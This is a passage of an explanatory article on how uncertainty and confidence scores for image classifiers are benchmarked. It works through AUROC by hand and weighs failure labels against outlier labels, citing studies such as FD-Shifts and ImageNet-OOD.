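# How to benchmark uncertainty estimates for classifiers: what a fair comparison should measure

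## What do uncertainty methods for classifiers do, and how are they usually compared?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as handwritten digits into ten numerals or retinal scans into diseased and healthy. It returns a label for every input, even one unlike any of the training examples. An uncertainty method gives each label a confidence score, and a higher score means that the label deserves more trust. Usually, labels with high scores are accepted automatically, while inputs with low scores go to a person or a further test. Researchers have proposed many such scores over the past decade, mostly for images, but the benchmarks used to compare them differ in what a good score should identify.

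### From image to decision

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that separates apes from bears as its running example. The layers of the network turn the pixels of a photograph into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for ape and 0.6 for bear. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives 7.39/(7.39 + 1.82), or 80%, for ape and 20% for bear. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here "ape", and the simplest confidence score is that probability, 0.80.

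A detector compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it accepts the photograph and keeps the label "ape", but with a threshold of 0.9, it rejects it. An operator can use held-out data to choose a threshold that meets a target, such as rejecting only 20% of inputs or keeping the error rate among accepted inputs at or below 5%.

Neither target requires calibration, which would mean that predictions scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs and gives every prediction a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which predictions to reject, because rejection depends on how the scores rank the inputs.

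Softmax probabilities, taken at face value, are a poor guide to uncertainty, as *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains. Training rewards accurate labels more than accurate probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to one, so a classifier that reads zip-code digits cannot return "none of the above" when it is shown a squashed bug. Adding an eleventh class for everything else does not solve the problem, because nobody has training data that represent everything else. The exponential in the softmax makes the problem worse. In one example, raising the logit for "ape" from 2.0 to 3.0 raises its probability from 80% to 92%.

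### The families of scores

The softmax baseline uses the highest predicted probability as a confidence score and needs nothing beyond the trained classifier. Predictive entropy uses all the predicted probabilities and is greatest when they are equal, so its negative serves as a confidence score. The two scores rank inputs identically when there are two classes but can rank them differently when there are more.

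Other methods use several predictions for the same image. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, so repeated passes (fifty in the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues) give slightly different predictions. A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points. With both methods, the score can come from the average prediction or from the disagreement between the individual predictions.

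Averaging can hide that disagreement. If two networks each return 50% ape and 50% bear, their average is the same as if one returned 100% ape and the other 100% bear. Mutual information, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, is zero in the first case and one bit in the second. Researchers associate the first case with aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and the second with epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about the right model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. They explain that independently trained networks reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout passes stay close to a single one. They also report that the advantage narrows once each network is well calibrated. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one.

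Learned confidence heads are extra outputs trained to estimate whether the classifier is right. ConfidNet, for example, learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which is known only during training. Some methods train the head and the classifier together, which also changes the classifier's predictions.

Distance scores are computed from the features instead of the final probabilities. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class. It then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest Gaussian, allowing for its shape and spread, and a shorter distance means higher confidence.

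Logit and energy scores use the overall magnitude of the logits, which the softmax discards. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the pairs (2.0, 0.6) and (12.0, 10.6) both give 80% for ape. The maximum logit is 2.0 for the first pair and 12.0 for the second. The energy score in its confidence form, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, is 2.2 and 12.2. Supporters of these scores argue that the magnitude helps to show whether an image resembles any known class.

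### The inputs a detector might have to catch

An input can be suspicious for several reasons. The table extends the ape-and-bear example, and its meerkat and house number come from the original illustration.

| Kind of input | Example | Can the predicted label be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous in-distribution (ID) image | A dark, furry back that could belong to either animal | Yes, partly by luck |
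| Plain ID mistake | A clear photograph of a familiar kind of ape, labelled "bear" | No |
| Corrupted image | A bear under heavy blur | Yes |
| Unfamiliar subtype of a known class | An ape of a species missing from the training data | Yes |
| Near unseen class | A meerkat | No |
| Far unseen class | A house number | No |
| Adversarial input | An ape photograph with small pixel changes computed to produce "bear" | Not if the attack succeeds |

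Corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes are both covariate shifts, meaning that the input has changed but the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. For example, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco may encounter snow on the road, or a medical classifier may receive images from another hospital's scanner. Covariate shifts and unseen classes together make up out-of-distribution (OOD) input, although the "OOD" tests in many papers include only unseen classes.

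These inputs lie in different places in feature space, so a score can detect one kind well and another poorly. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, place typical ID errors close to the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary or the image is enough to change the label. OOD inputs lie outside the training distribution or far out in its tail, and adversarial inputs can lie anywhere the classifier is wrong, including small pockets deep inside a class's own region where training data are sparse. A house number may therefore have a high softmax probability because it is far from the boundary, but a poor Mahalanobis score because it is also far from every cluster of training data. An ambiguous ape may have a low softmax probability because it is near the boundary, but a good Mahalanobis score because it is also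 near the training data.

### AUROC by hand

Comparing scores requires a measure that does not depend on one choice of threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts against the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

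| Score | Image | Predicted label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Ape | Ape | Yes |
| 0.95 | Bear | Bear | Yes |
| 0.90 | Ape | Bear | No |
| 0.80 | Ape | Ape | Yes |
| 0.65 | Bear | Bear | Yes |
| 0.55 | Meerkat | Bear | No |

Pairing each of the four correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. Two of the correct predictions score above the mislabelled ape, and all four score above the meerkat. Six of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the failure AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%. Replacing 0.98 with 0.9999 would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

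The same scores, which were mediocre at the previous task, can also be used to detect whether each image comes from a known class. Five images do, and all five score above the meerkat, which does not, so the AUROC for detecting the unseen class is 100%.

Papers often report two other measures alongside the AUROC. FPR at 95% TPR is the share of inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs it should accept. In the failure task above, a threshold that accepts all four correct predictions also accepts one of the two wrong ones, so the FPR is 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common the target is, so the same AUPR can be impressive on one test set and trivial on another.

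### One baseline for two tasks

Much current practice goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper set out two problems: predicting whether a classifier will err on a test input, and predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It used the softmax baseline for both.

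On error prediction, the baseline reached an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 93% for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 87% for similar photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). The classifiers' error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%. For OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed in photographs of scenes, and the baseline separated them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95% and from CIFAR-100 images with 91%. A score can work as a ranking and still mislead as a probability. For example, the digit classifier gave pure Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher.

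In these experiments, unfamiliar inputs were harder to detect when they resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* gave an AUROC of 80% for detecting words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an alternative to their own baseline, a module that uses a reconstruction of an input to judge how normal the input is. On a speech task, it raised the average AUROC for OOD detection from 80% to 97%. However, the distorted recordings used as OOD inputs hardly raised the speech classifier's error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered it a strength that the module detects such inputs, since an operator may want to know about unfamiliar input in any case. But for an operator who wants only to stop wrong answers, the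 module would reject many inputs needlessly.

In describing its OOD test, the paper counts only correctly classified test images as in-distribution in one passage and all test images in another. The reported base rates fit the first description better, because against noise they differ between CIFAR-10 (49%) and CIFAR-100 (43%) even though both test sets hold 10,000 images. Under that description, the OOD task excludes test images that the classifier gets wrong.

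The paper leaves adversarial inputs to a separate one. It recommends that later work test on varied tasks and architectures and compare each new score with the softmax baseline of the same classifier. It also recommends reporting the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for detecting errors.

### Four fields, four test protocols

Later research separated the two tasks. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues described four fields with much the same stated purpose, catching a classifier's errors before they do harm, but different ways of testing for it.

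| Field | Usual test inputs | What earns a good result | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | ID test set | Correct predictions score above wrong ones | Failure AUROC |
| Selective classification | ID test set | Few errors among accepted inputs | Selective risk at a given coverage |
| OOD detection | ID test set plus unseen classes | ID inputs score above OOD inputs | AUROC for ID against OOD |
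| Predictive uncertainty | Mostly ID test sets | Accurate probabilities | Negative log-likelihood, Brier score |

Selective classification, which lets a classifier abstain, is the oldest of these. The idea goes back at least to C. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Its two measures are coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among them. With a threshold of 0.85 on the six images above, coverage is 50% and selective risk is one in three.

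Research on predictive uncertainty uses measures that mix ranking with calibration, such as the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. For the ape with probability 0.80, the negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and the Brier score is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Both measures need a probability for each class, so neither can evaluate a raw Mahalanobis distance.

Even similar methods were developed in separate fields. ConfidNet came from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification, and DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch from OOD detection. All three learn a confidence score during training, but according to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody had compared them before FD-Shifts, their benchmark for scores from all four fields. Adversarial detection was even more separate. In 2020, Lust and Condurache treated it as a field of its own and found that researchers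 evaluated each method only in the set-up of the field it came from.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) still runs separate tests for misclassified, OOD and corrupted images, using aleatoric uncertainty as the score for misclassified images and epistemic uncertainty for the other two. There is some evidence for using different scores for different tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information did best at OOD detection, while selective prediction required a measure matched to the task's loss. But a deployed detector receives all these inputs in one stream, with no labels to show which score applies. The range of test inputs is also often narrow. *VOLTA* (2026) criticizes the many studies that still test OOD detection on a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers.

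Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, show how this can leave a user unable to choose between two classifiers. They trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its softmax scores were worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions, as measured by AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages. A comparison of OOD detection would therefore favor the CutMix network, while a comparison of selective classification would probably favor the other. Which network would let fewer wrong answers through depends on the inputs it receives and on what the user counts as a failure.

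## Should a detector be credited for catching errors or for catching unfamiliar inputs?

Scoring a detector requires a label for each test input that marks whether the detector should have rejected it, and researchers use two kinds. The failure label is 1 when the classifier predicts the wrong class and 0 when it predicts the right one. The outlier label is 1 when the input comes from a different source than the training data and 0 otherwise, whatever the classifier predicted. Benchmark builders usually assign the outlier label by dataset, giving 0 to images in the test split that accompanies the training data and 1 to images from another collection.

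| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Both labels: accept | Failure label: reject; outlier label: accept |
| Unfamiliar input | Failure label: accept; outlier label: reject | Both labels: reject |

A detector can be scored on whether it flags the classifier's errors or on whether it flags unfamiliar inputs. Both rules reward it for accepting a clear photograph of a bear that the classifier labels "bear", and for flagging a house number, since any label the classifier gives it is wrong. The rules differ when the classifier labels an ape "bear" even though it was trained on apes. Scoring by unfamiliarity rewards the detector for accepting that prediction, although the error would mislead a user as much as a mislabelled house number would.

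A detector can also reject an unfamiliar image that the classifier labeled correctly, such as a heavily blurred bear still classified as "bear". Rejecting it prevents no error and makes a person review an image that the classifier had already handled. Safety engineers call this a loss of availability, meaning that the system is less often ready to give a correct answer. This can't happen with unseen classes, because a classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" is always wrong about a meerkat.

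### Eight images of apes and bears

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight test images for their ape-and-bear classifier. Images 5 and 6 show apes of breeds missing from the training data, image 7 shows a meerkat, and image 8 shows a house number. Suppose images 1 and 2 are ordinary in-distribution photographs, images 3 and 4 are blurred, and the classifier is right only on images 1, 3 and 5.

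| Image | Classifier | Failure label | Outlier label (unseen classes only) | Outlier label (any shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Ordinary | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Blurred | Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Blurred | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. New breed of ape | Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. New breed of ape | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Meerkat | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. House number | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

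The outlier label needs two columns because people can reasonably disagree about whether a blurred bear comes from "a different source". A detector that matched the failure label perfectly would accept images 1, 3 and 5 and let no errors through. A perfect detector of unseen classes would accept six images, three of them misclassified, giving a selective risk of 50% at 75% coverage. A perfect detector of any shift would accept only images 1 and 2, one of them misclassified, giving the same selective risk at 25% coverage.

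Evaluating on the outlier label can also favor the worse of two rankings. Suppose a score ranks the images, from most to least trusted, as 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 2, 8. Every correct prediction is above every wrong one, so the failure AUROC is 100%. If only unseen classes count as outliers, one of the twelve pairs of a known-class image and an outlier is in the wrong order (image 2 is below the meerkat), so the outlier AUROC is 92%. Moving image 2, the ordinary photograph that the classifier got wrong, to the top raises the outlier AUROC to 100%, so a developer who tuned the score on the outlier label would keep the change, even though it lowers the failure AUROC to 80%.

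### The argument for the failure label

Jaeger and colleagues start from the purpose that all four fields share, which is to catch a classifier's errors before they do harm. Given that purpose, the outlier label is only a proxy for error, and using it assumes that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on other data.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out that a benchmark can easily measure a classifier's errors, because it already has the true labels and only has to run the classifier to find out which predictions are wrong. The usual reason for using a stand-in, that the real target is hard to measure, doesn't apply. Using unfamiliar inputs as the stand-in also biases the score in a known direction, since it credits a detector for accepting in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as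 image 2. The paper therefore argues that wherever there is a defined classifier whose errors matter, those errors should be the ground truth.

Guérin and colleagues define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and they call everything else "out of model scope". With this definition, benchmark designers don't have to decide where unfamiliarity begins. Guérin and colleagues show how arbitrary that decision can be by brightening CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the images got brighter. Anyone who builds an outlier test from these images has to choose the step at which they count as out-of-distribution. At the first step, a detector that rejected every image would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

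They then measured how far OOD detection falls short as a stand-in for error detection. They paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets and ran two networks on each pair, for 54 scenarios. Three of the OOD sets had unseen classes, three had covariate shift (altered brightness, blur or pixelation), and three had adversarial images. They used the outlier labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. With unseen classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

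The shortfall depends on the mix of inputs. If half of them belong to unseen classes and the classifier errs on 5% of the rest, a perfect detector of unseen classes misses about 5% of all errors. If only one input in a hundred belongs to an unseen class, the same detector misses about five errors in six. Benchmarks with large OOD sets therefore understate the shortfall for any system that mostly receives familiar inputs.

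Real detectors also compared differently under the two labels. Guérin and colleagues tested six, and for five of them chose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, needs no threshold because it draws boxes around the training features and rejects whatever falls outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way on OOD inputs.

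The choice of label also affects how to build a detector. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are in-distribution by definition, but an error detector should not learn to treat them as normal. Leaving such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and lowered precision by too little to show in the rounded averages.

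Averly and Chao (2023) reached the same position at about the same time in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They proposed a model-specific definition, under which a detector should find the examples that the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever makes them difficult. They kept the name "OOD detection" for this task, so readers have to check whether a reported OOD result is for detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs.

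Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that a detector should reject predictions a person would disagree with and keep those a person would endorse. They use the dataset's human annotations to stand for that person's judgment, so in practice the target is again the failure label. The treatment of misclassified in-distribution images reversed one of their comparisons. When all ImageNet test images counted as in-distribution, the softmax baseline's FPR at 95% TPR was 27.5% worse than that of GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. When only the correctly classified images counted, the baseline was 16.6% better.

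In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. They then measured the detection error rate, which is the share of inputs where the detector rejected a correct prediction or accepted a wrong one. Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, none of the other eight scores consistently beat the softmax baseline by a significant margin. On the VGG-19 network, for example, the baseline averaged 31.8%, against 33.7% for ReAct (which clips unusually large features) and 68.3% for ViM (which combines features with logits). With a stricter threshold that accepts only 95% of those training images, ReAct was slightly ahead, at 21.2% against 21.8%. Four of the eight test sets contain only unseen classes, and on those a detector that rejects everything has an error rate of zero, so the average favors strict detectors.

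Labeling inputs by whether the model fails on them has since become established in research on safety monitoring. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, in or out of distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing and treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. It also widens the scope to inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate", which suits tasks where an output can be nearly right.

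### What newer detectors were detecting

Even if the failure label favors the softmax baseline, the newer scores might still be better at finding unseen classes, the task their developers tested them on. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset of unseen classes. They intended the images to otherwise look like the training images, so that a detector could not succeed by noticing a different photographic style.

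The known classes were the thousand in ImageNet-1K, a standard training set. Yang and colleagues drew the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered in the same way. They removed every class that contains a known class or is contained in one. They also removed all organisms, because the category tree misses relations such as cattle being herbivores. Another rule dealt with coarse decision boundaries, because a network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unfamiliar animal. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can visually distinguish from the known ones, and six more checking the images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

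They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for seven of the scores. OpenImage-O is an older set of unseen-class images from outside the ImageNet family. Max-Cosine is another logit-based score, and ASH-B is another feature-based score.

| Score | OpenImage-O, outlier label | ImageNet-OOD, outlier label | ImageNet-OOD, failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
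| Softmax baseline | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |

Under the outlier label, ASH-B beats the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where the best score beats it by 0.9 points. Under the failure label, the baseline comes first on both datasets. ReAct does poorly here, but Guérin and colleagues found that it improved error detection on smaller images.

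The maximum logit beats the baseline by 0.7 points under the outlier label but trails it by 2.8 under the failure label, although a detector should reject unseen-class images under both. To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores rank each kind of image. Both scores ranked unseen-class images almost identically, and the baseline was slightly better at ranking correctly classified ID images high. The maximum logit ranked more of the *misclassified* ID images high. Its gain under the outlier label therefore came from ranking the classifier's mistakes higher, just as moving image 2 to the top raised the outlier AUROC in the ape-and-bear example.

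Yang and colleagues extend this conclusion to newer detectors generally, but their breakdown compares only the maximum logit with the baseline. ViM and ASH-B show no gain over the baseline on ImageNet-OOD, so there is none to explain. On OpenImage-O, ASH-B shows the same kind of reversal, beating the baseline by 5.5 points under the outlier label but trailing it by 1.7 under the failure label.

Newer scores were also more sensitive than the baseline to style changes that don't affect the class. In one example, the classifier still recognized an ostrich after the photograph was zoomed in, and its softmax probability was 98%, still higher than for 95% of the unseen-class images. ViM had ranked the ostrich above 99% of those images before the zoom, but above only 62% afterwards. When the known classes appeared as sketches, every score tended to rank the unseen-class photographs above the sketches.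 The AUROC was 46% for the baseline and 32% for ViM, compared with 50% for random guessing. A user who wants to find new classes would therefore get many false alarms from sketches of known ones, and more from ViM than from the baseline.

### The case for the outlier label

A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. With two classes, a classifier that guesses is right half the time, and the failure label counts each lucky guess as a prediction worth keeping. In a large benchmark, though, much of this luck averages out. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar apes and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. A score that only separates the familiar from the unfamiliar then has a failure AUROC of 78%, even though the classifier is right about half of the apes the score ranks low. The failure label therefore still rewards caution about unfamiliar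 apes. But the average doesn't show whether the classifier will do as well on the next unfamiliar species, and an operator with no evidence about that may prefer to reject all unfamiliar inputs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that deals more directly with predictions that are right by luck. It borrows the term "out of model scope" but applies it to inputs whose internal representation in the network lacks the features that the output normally relies on. The system would discard a prediction on such an input even if it were right. Like the failure label, this criterion depends on the model, but it concerns the basis for a prediction instead of its outcome. Using it as a ground truth would require knowing which features matter, which is much harder than checking whether a prediction is correct.

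Failure labels also depend on the classifier. Retraining a network changes which images it gets wrong, so a detector's test results have to be recomputed, and two methods that train different classifiers are no longer scored against the same labels. Outlier labels stay fixed when the classifier changes, but this means the detector is still expected to reject the same inputs after the classifier improves, even when the new classifier handles many of them correctly.

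Some applications have no classifier, so there are no classification errors to catch. A factory, for example, may want to flag odd-looking parts without having sorted them into classes. Jaeger and colleagues exempt anomaly detection from their argument for this reason. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, groups OOD detection with anomaly, novelty and outlier detection and with open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also recognize that an input belongs to none of its classes. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still defined the task as finding samples outside the training categories. Finding unfamiliar inputs can also be the goal when there is a classifier. Yang and colleagues mention systems that look for new object categories in order to collect data and keep learning. For such a system, flagging an ape from a known category is a false alarm,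 even if the classifier mislabelled it "bear".

Even if the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs, a classifier's scores may still be a poor way to do it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the softmax baseline measures doubt about which known class applies and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. Familiar inputs can also be hard to separate from unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are in-distribution but have uncertain labels, and logit-based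 scores separated them from unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

An example from Li and colleagues shows why benchmark designers have to choose a label before judging a score. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used a second dataset, SNLI, as OOD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID sentence pairs, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to detect OOD inputs. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and accepting those would be right under the failure label.

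A method that models the training data directly, without using the classifier, has the same problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each number by its exact density under the familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives about 92%, the best possible, but only because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. The same rule would fail if they tended to be smaller. How well an outlier score performs therefore depends on which outliers the benchmark builder chose.

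Rewarding the detection of covariate shift can even make the classifier worse. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of OOD images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unseen-class datasets they tried, but it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. A hospital that used it would get more wrong diagnoses after a scanner upgrade than one that used ordinary training.

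### Choosing the label by purpose

| Purpose | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| Keep wrong predictions away from a decision | Failure label |
| Find new categories to label and learn | Outlier label, with unseen classes as the only outliers |
| Notice a new scanner, site or camera fault | Outlier label, with covariate shifts as outliers |
| Screen data that have no classes | Outlier label, with the anomalies of interest as outliers |

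A benchmark that labels outliers has to state which inputs it counts as outliers. If bears are a known class, a blurred photo of a bear is an outlier when the goal is to detect a new scanner, but not when the goal is to find new categories. For a system that accepts some predictions automatically and refers the rest to a person, it is better to label inputs by whether the classifier got them wrong, because the user has to deal with undetected errors and needless referrals.

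A system can have more than one of these purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, that distinguishes monitoring a model's input from monitoring its output. An input monitor checks whether the aircraft is still in the conditions the system was designed for, while an output monitor checks whether to trust the current prediction. If haze blurs a runway but the model still locates it correctly, an alert may be correct for the input monitor but a false alarm for the output monitor.

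## Should every method be judged on every kind of error?

A confidence score may rank images of unseen classes low, as it should, but still be high for many misclassified images of known classes. Researchers disagree about whether those mistakes should count against the score.

Jaeger and colleagues think every method should be judged on the whole range of failures, because the four fields share the goal of catching a classifier's errors. For most applications, they consider it unrealistic to assume that all failures come from unseen classes and none from blur or a new scanner. They also object to calling unseen classes "near OOD" when they resemble the known ones, because covariate shifts are even nearer to the training data, and papers on OOD detection leave these shifts out.

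Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), take the opposite view. They argue that there is no general uncertainty to measure, only a range of tasks, and that the best method depends on the task. Some tasks need a score that responds to one source of uncertainty and ignores the rest. In active learning, for example, a system chooses which images a person should label next. The score should flag a bear unlike any in the training data, but not a photograph too dark for anyone to recognize, because trying to label it would waste the person's time.

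### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the input, as in the photograph of a dark, furry back, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, so more data could reduce it.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives formulas for a simple case in which the two can be separated. Suppose that N training images look just like the new one and that s of them show apes. If every probability of "ape" was equally plausible at the start, the estimated probability is m = (s + 1)/(N + 2), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(N + 3). With no training images, m is 50% and the standard deviation is 29 percentage points. With 100 images, 50 of them apes, m is still 50%, but the standard deviation is only 5 points. The estimate is the same in both cases, but only in the second do we have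 evidence that the image really is ambiguous.

A neural network keeps no such count for each image. Researchers instead take several networks that all fit the training data, from an ensemble or from dropout, and compare their predictions. They measure the spread of each prediction by its entropy, H. With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into two parts:

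H(average prediction) = average of H(single prediction) + I(label; network)

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which network was right.

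The table works this out for two networks and four images, with entropies in bits.

| Image | Probability of "ape", network A | Probability of "ape", network B | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Dark, furry back | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Meerkat, networks disagree | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
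| Meerkat, networks agree | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, and in theory each part should catch a different kind of error. Expected entropy should catch mistakes on ambiguous in-distribution images, because each network's prediction is spread over several classes. Mutual information should catch mistakes on unseen classes, unfamiliar subtypes and corrupted images, because the networks can fit the training data and still disagree on these images. Predictive entropy should therefore catch some errors of each kind. In-distribution mistakes can belong to either group, since a classifier may also get a clear photograph wrong because it fits the training data poorly.

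In the last row, both networks confidently label a meerkat "ape", and all three scores are the same as for a clear ape. Mutual information detects unseen classes only if the networks disagree about them, and the theory assumes they do.

### Thirteen scores on the same failures

In their FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues compared twelve scores on convolutional networks:

- the softmax baseline, predictive entropy and maximum logit, each from a single pass and again from 50 dropout passes
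- expected entropy and mutual information, from the same dropout passes
- ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, and two scores from networks trained with Deep Gamblers

They then repeated the first eight on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. This kind of network processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also added the Mahalanobis score, which had recently given state-of-the-art results in OOD detection with vision transformers.

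The six training sets were wildlife photographs (iWildCam), ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS), tissue slides (CAMELYON), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN). Each had an in-distribution test, and four also had a test with unfamiliar subtypes or new sites. For CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues merged the classes into larger groups and withheld one original class per group from training. They also applied 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, producing 750,000 images for each dataset. Eleven tests used unseen classes, either from another dataset or from the 40% of classes withheld when training on house numbers and wildlife. In total, each kind of network had 23 tests. Results are averages over five training runs, except for the convolutional networks, which had ten runs on tissue slides and two on BREEDS.

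The next table shows some of the results for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Each number is the AURC (the selective risk averaged over all coverages) multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because the classifier gets every unseen-class image wrong, which raises all the scores in rows that include those images.

| Test inputs | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
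|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 | 77.2 | 76.0 |
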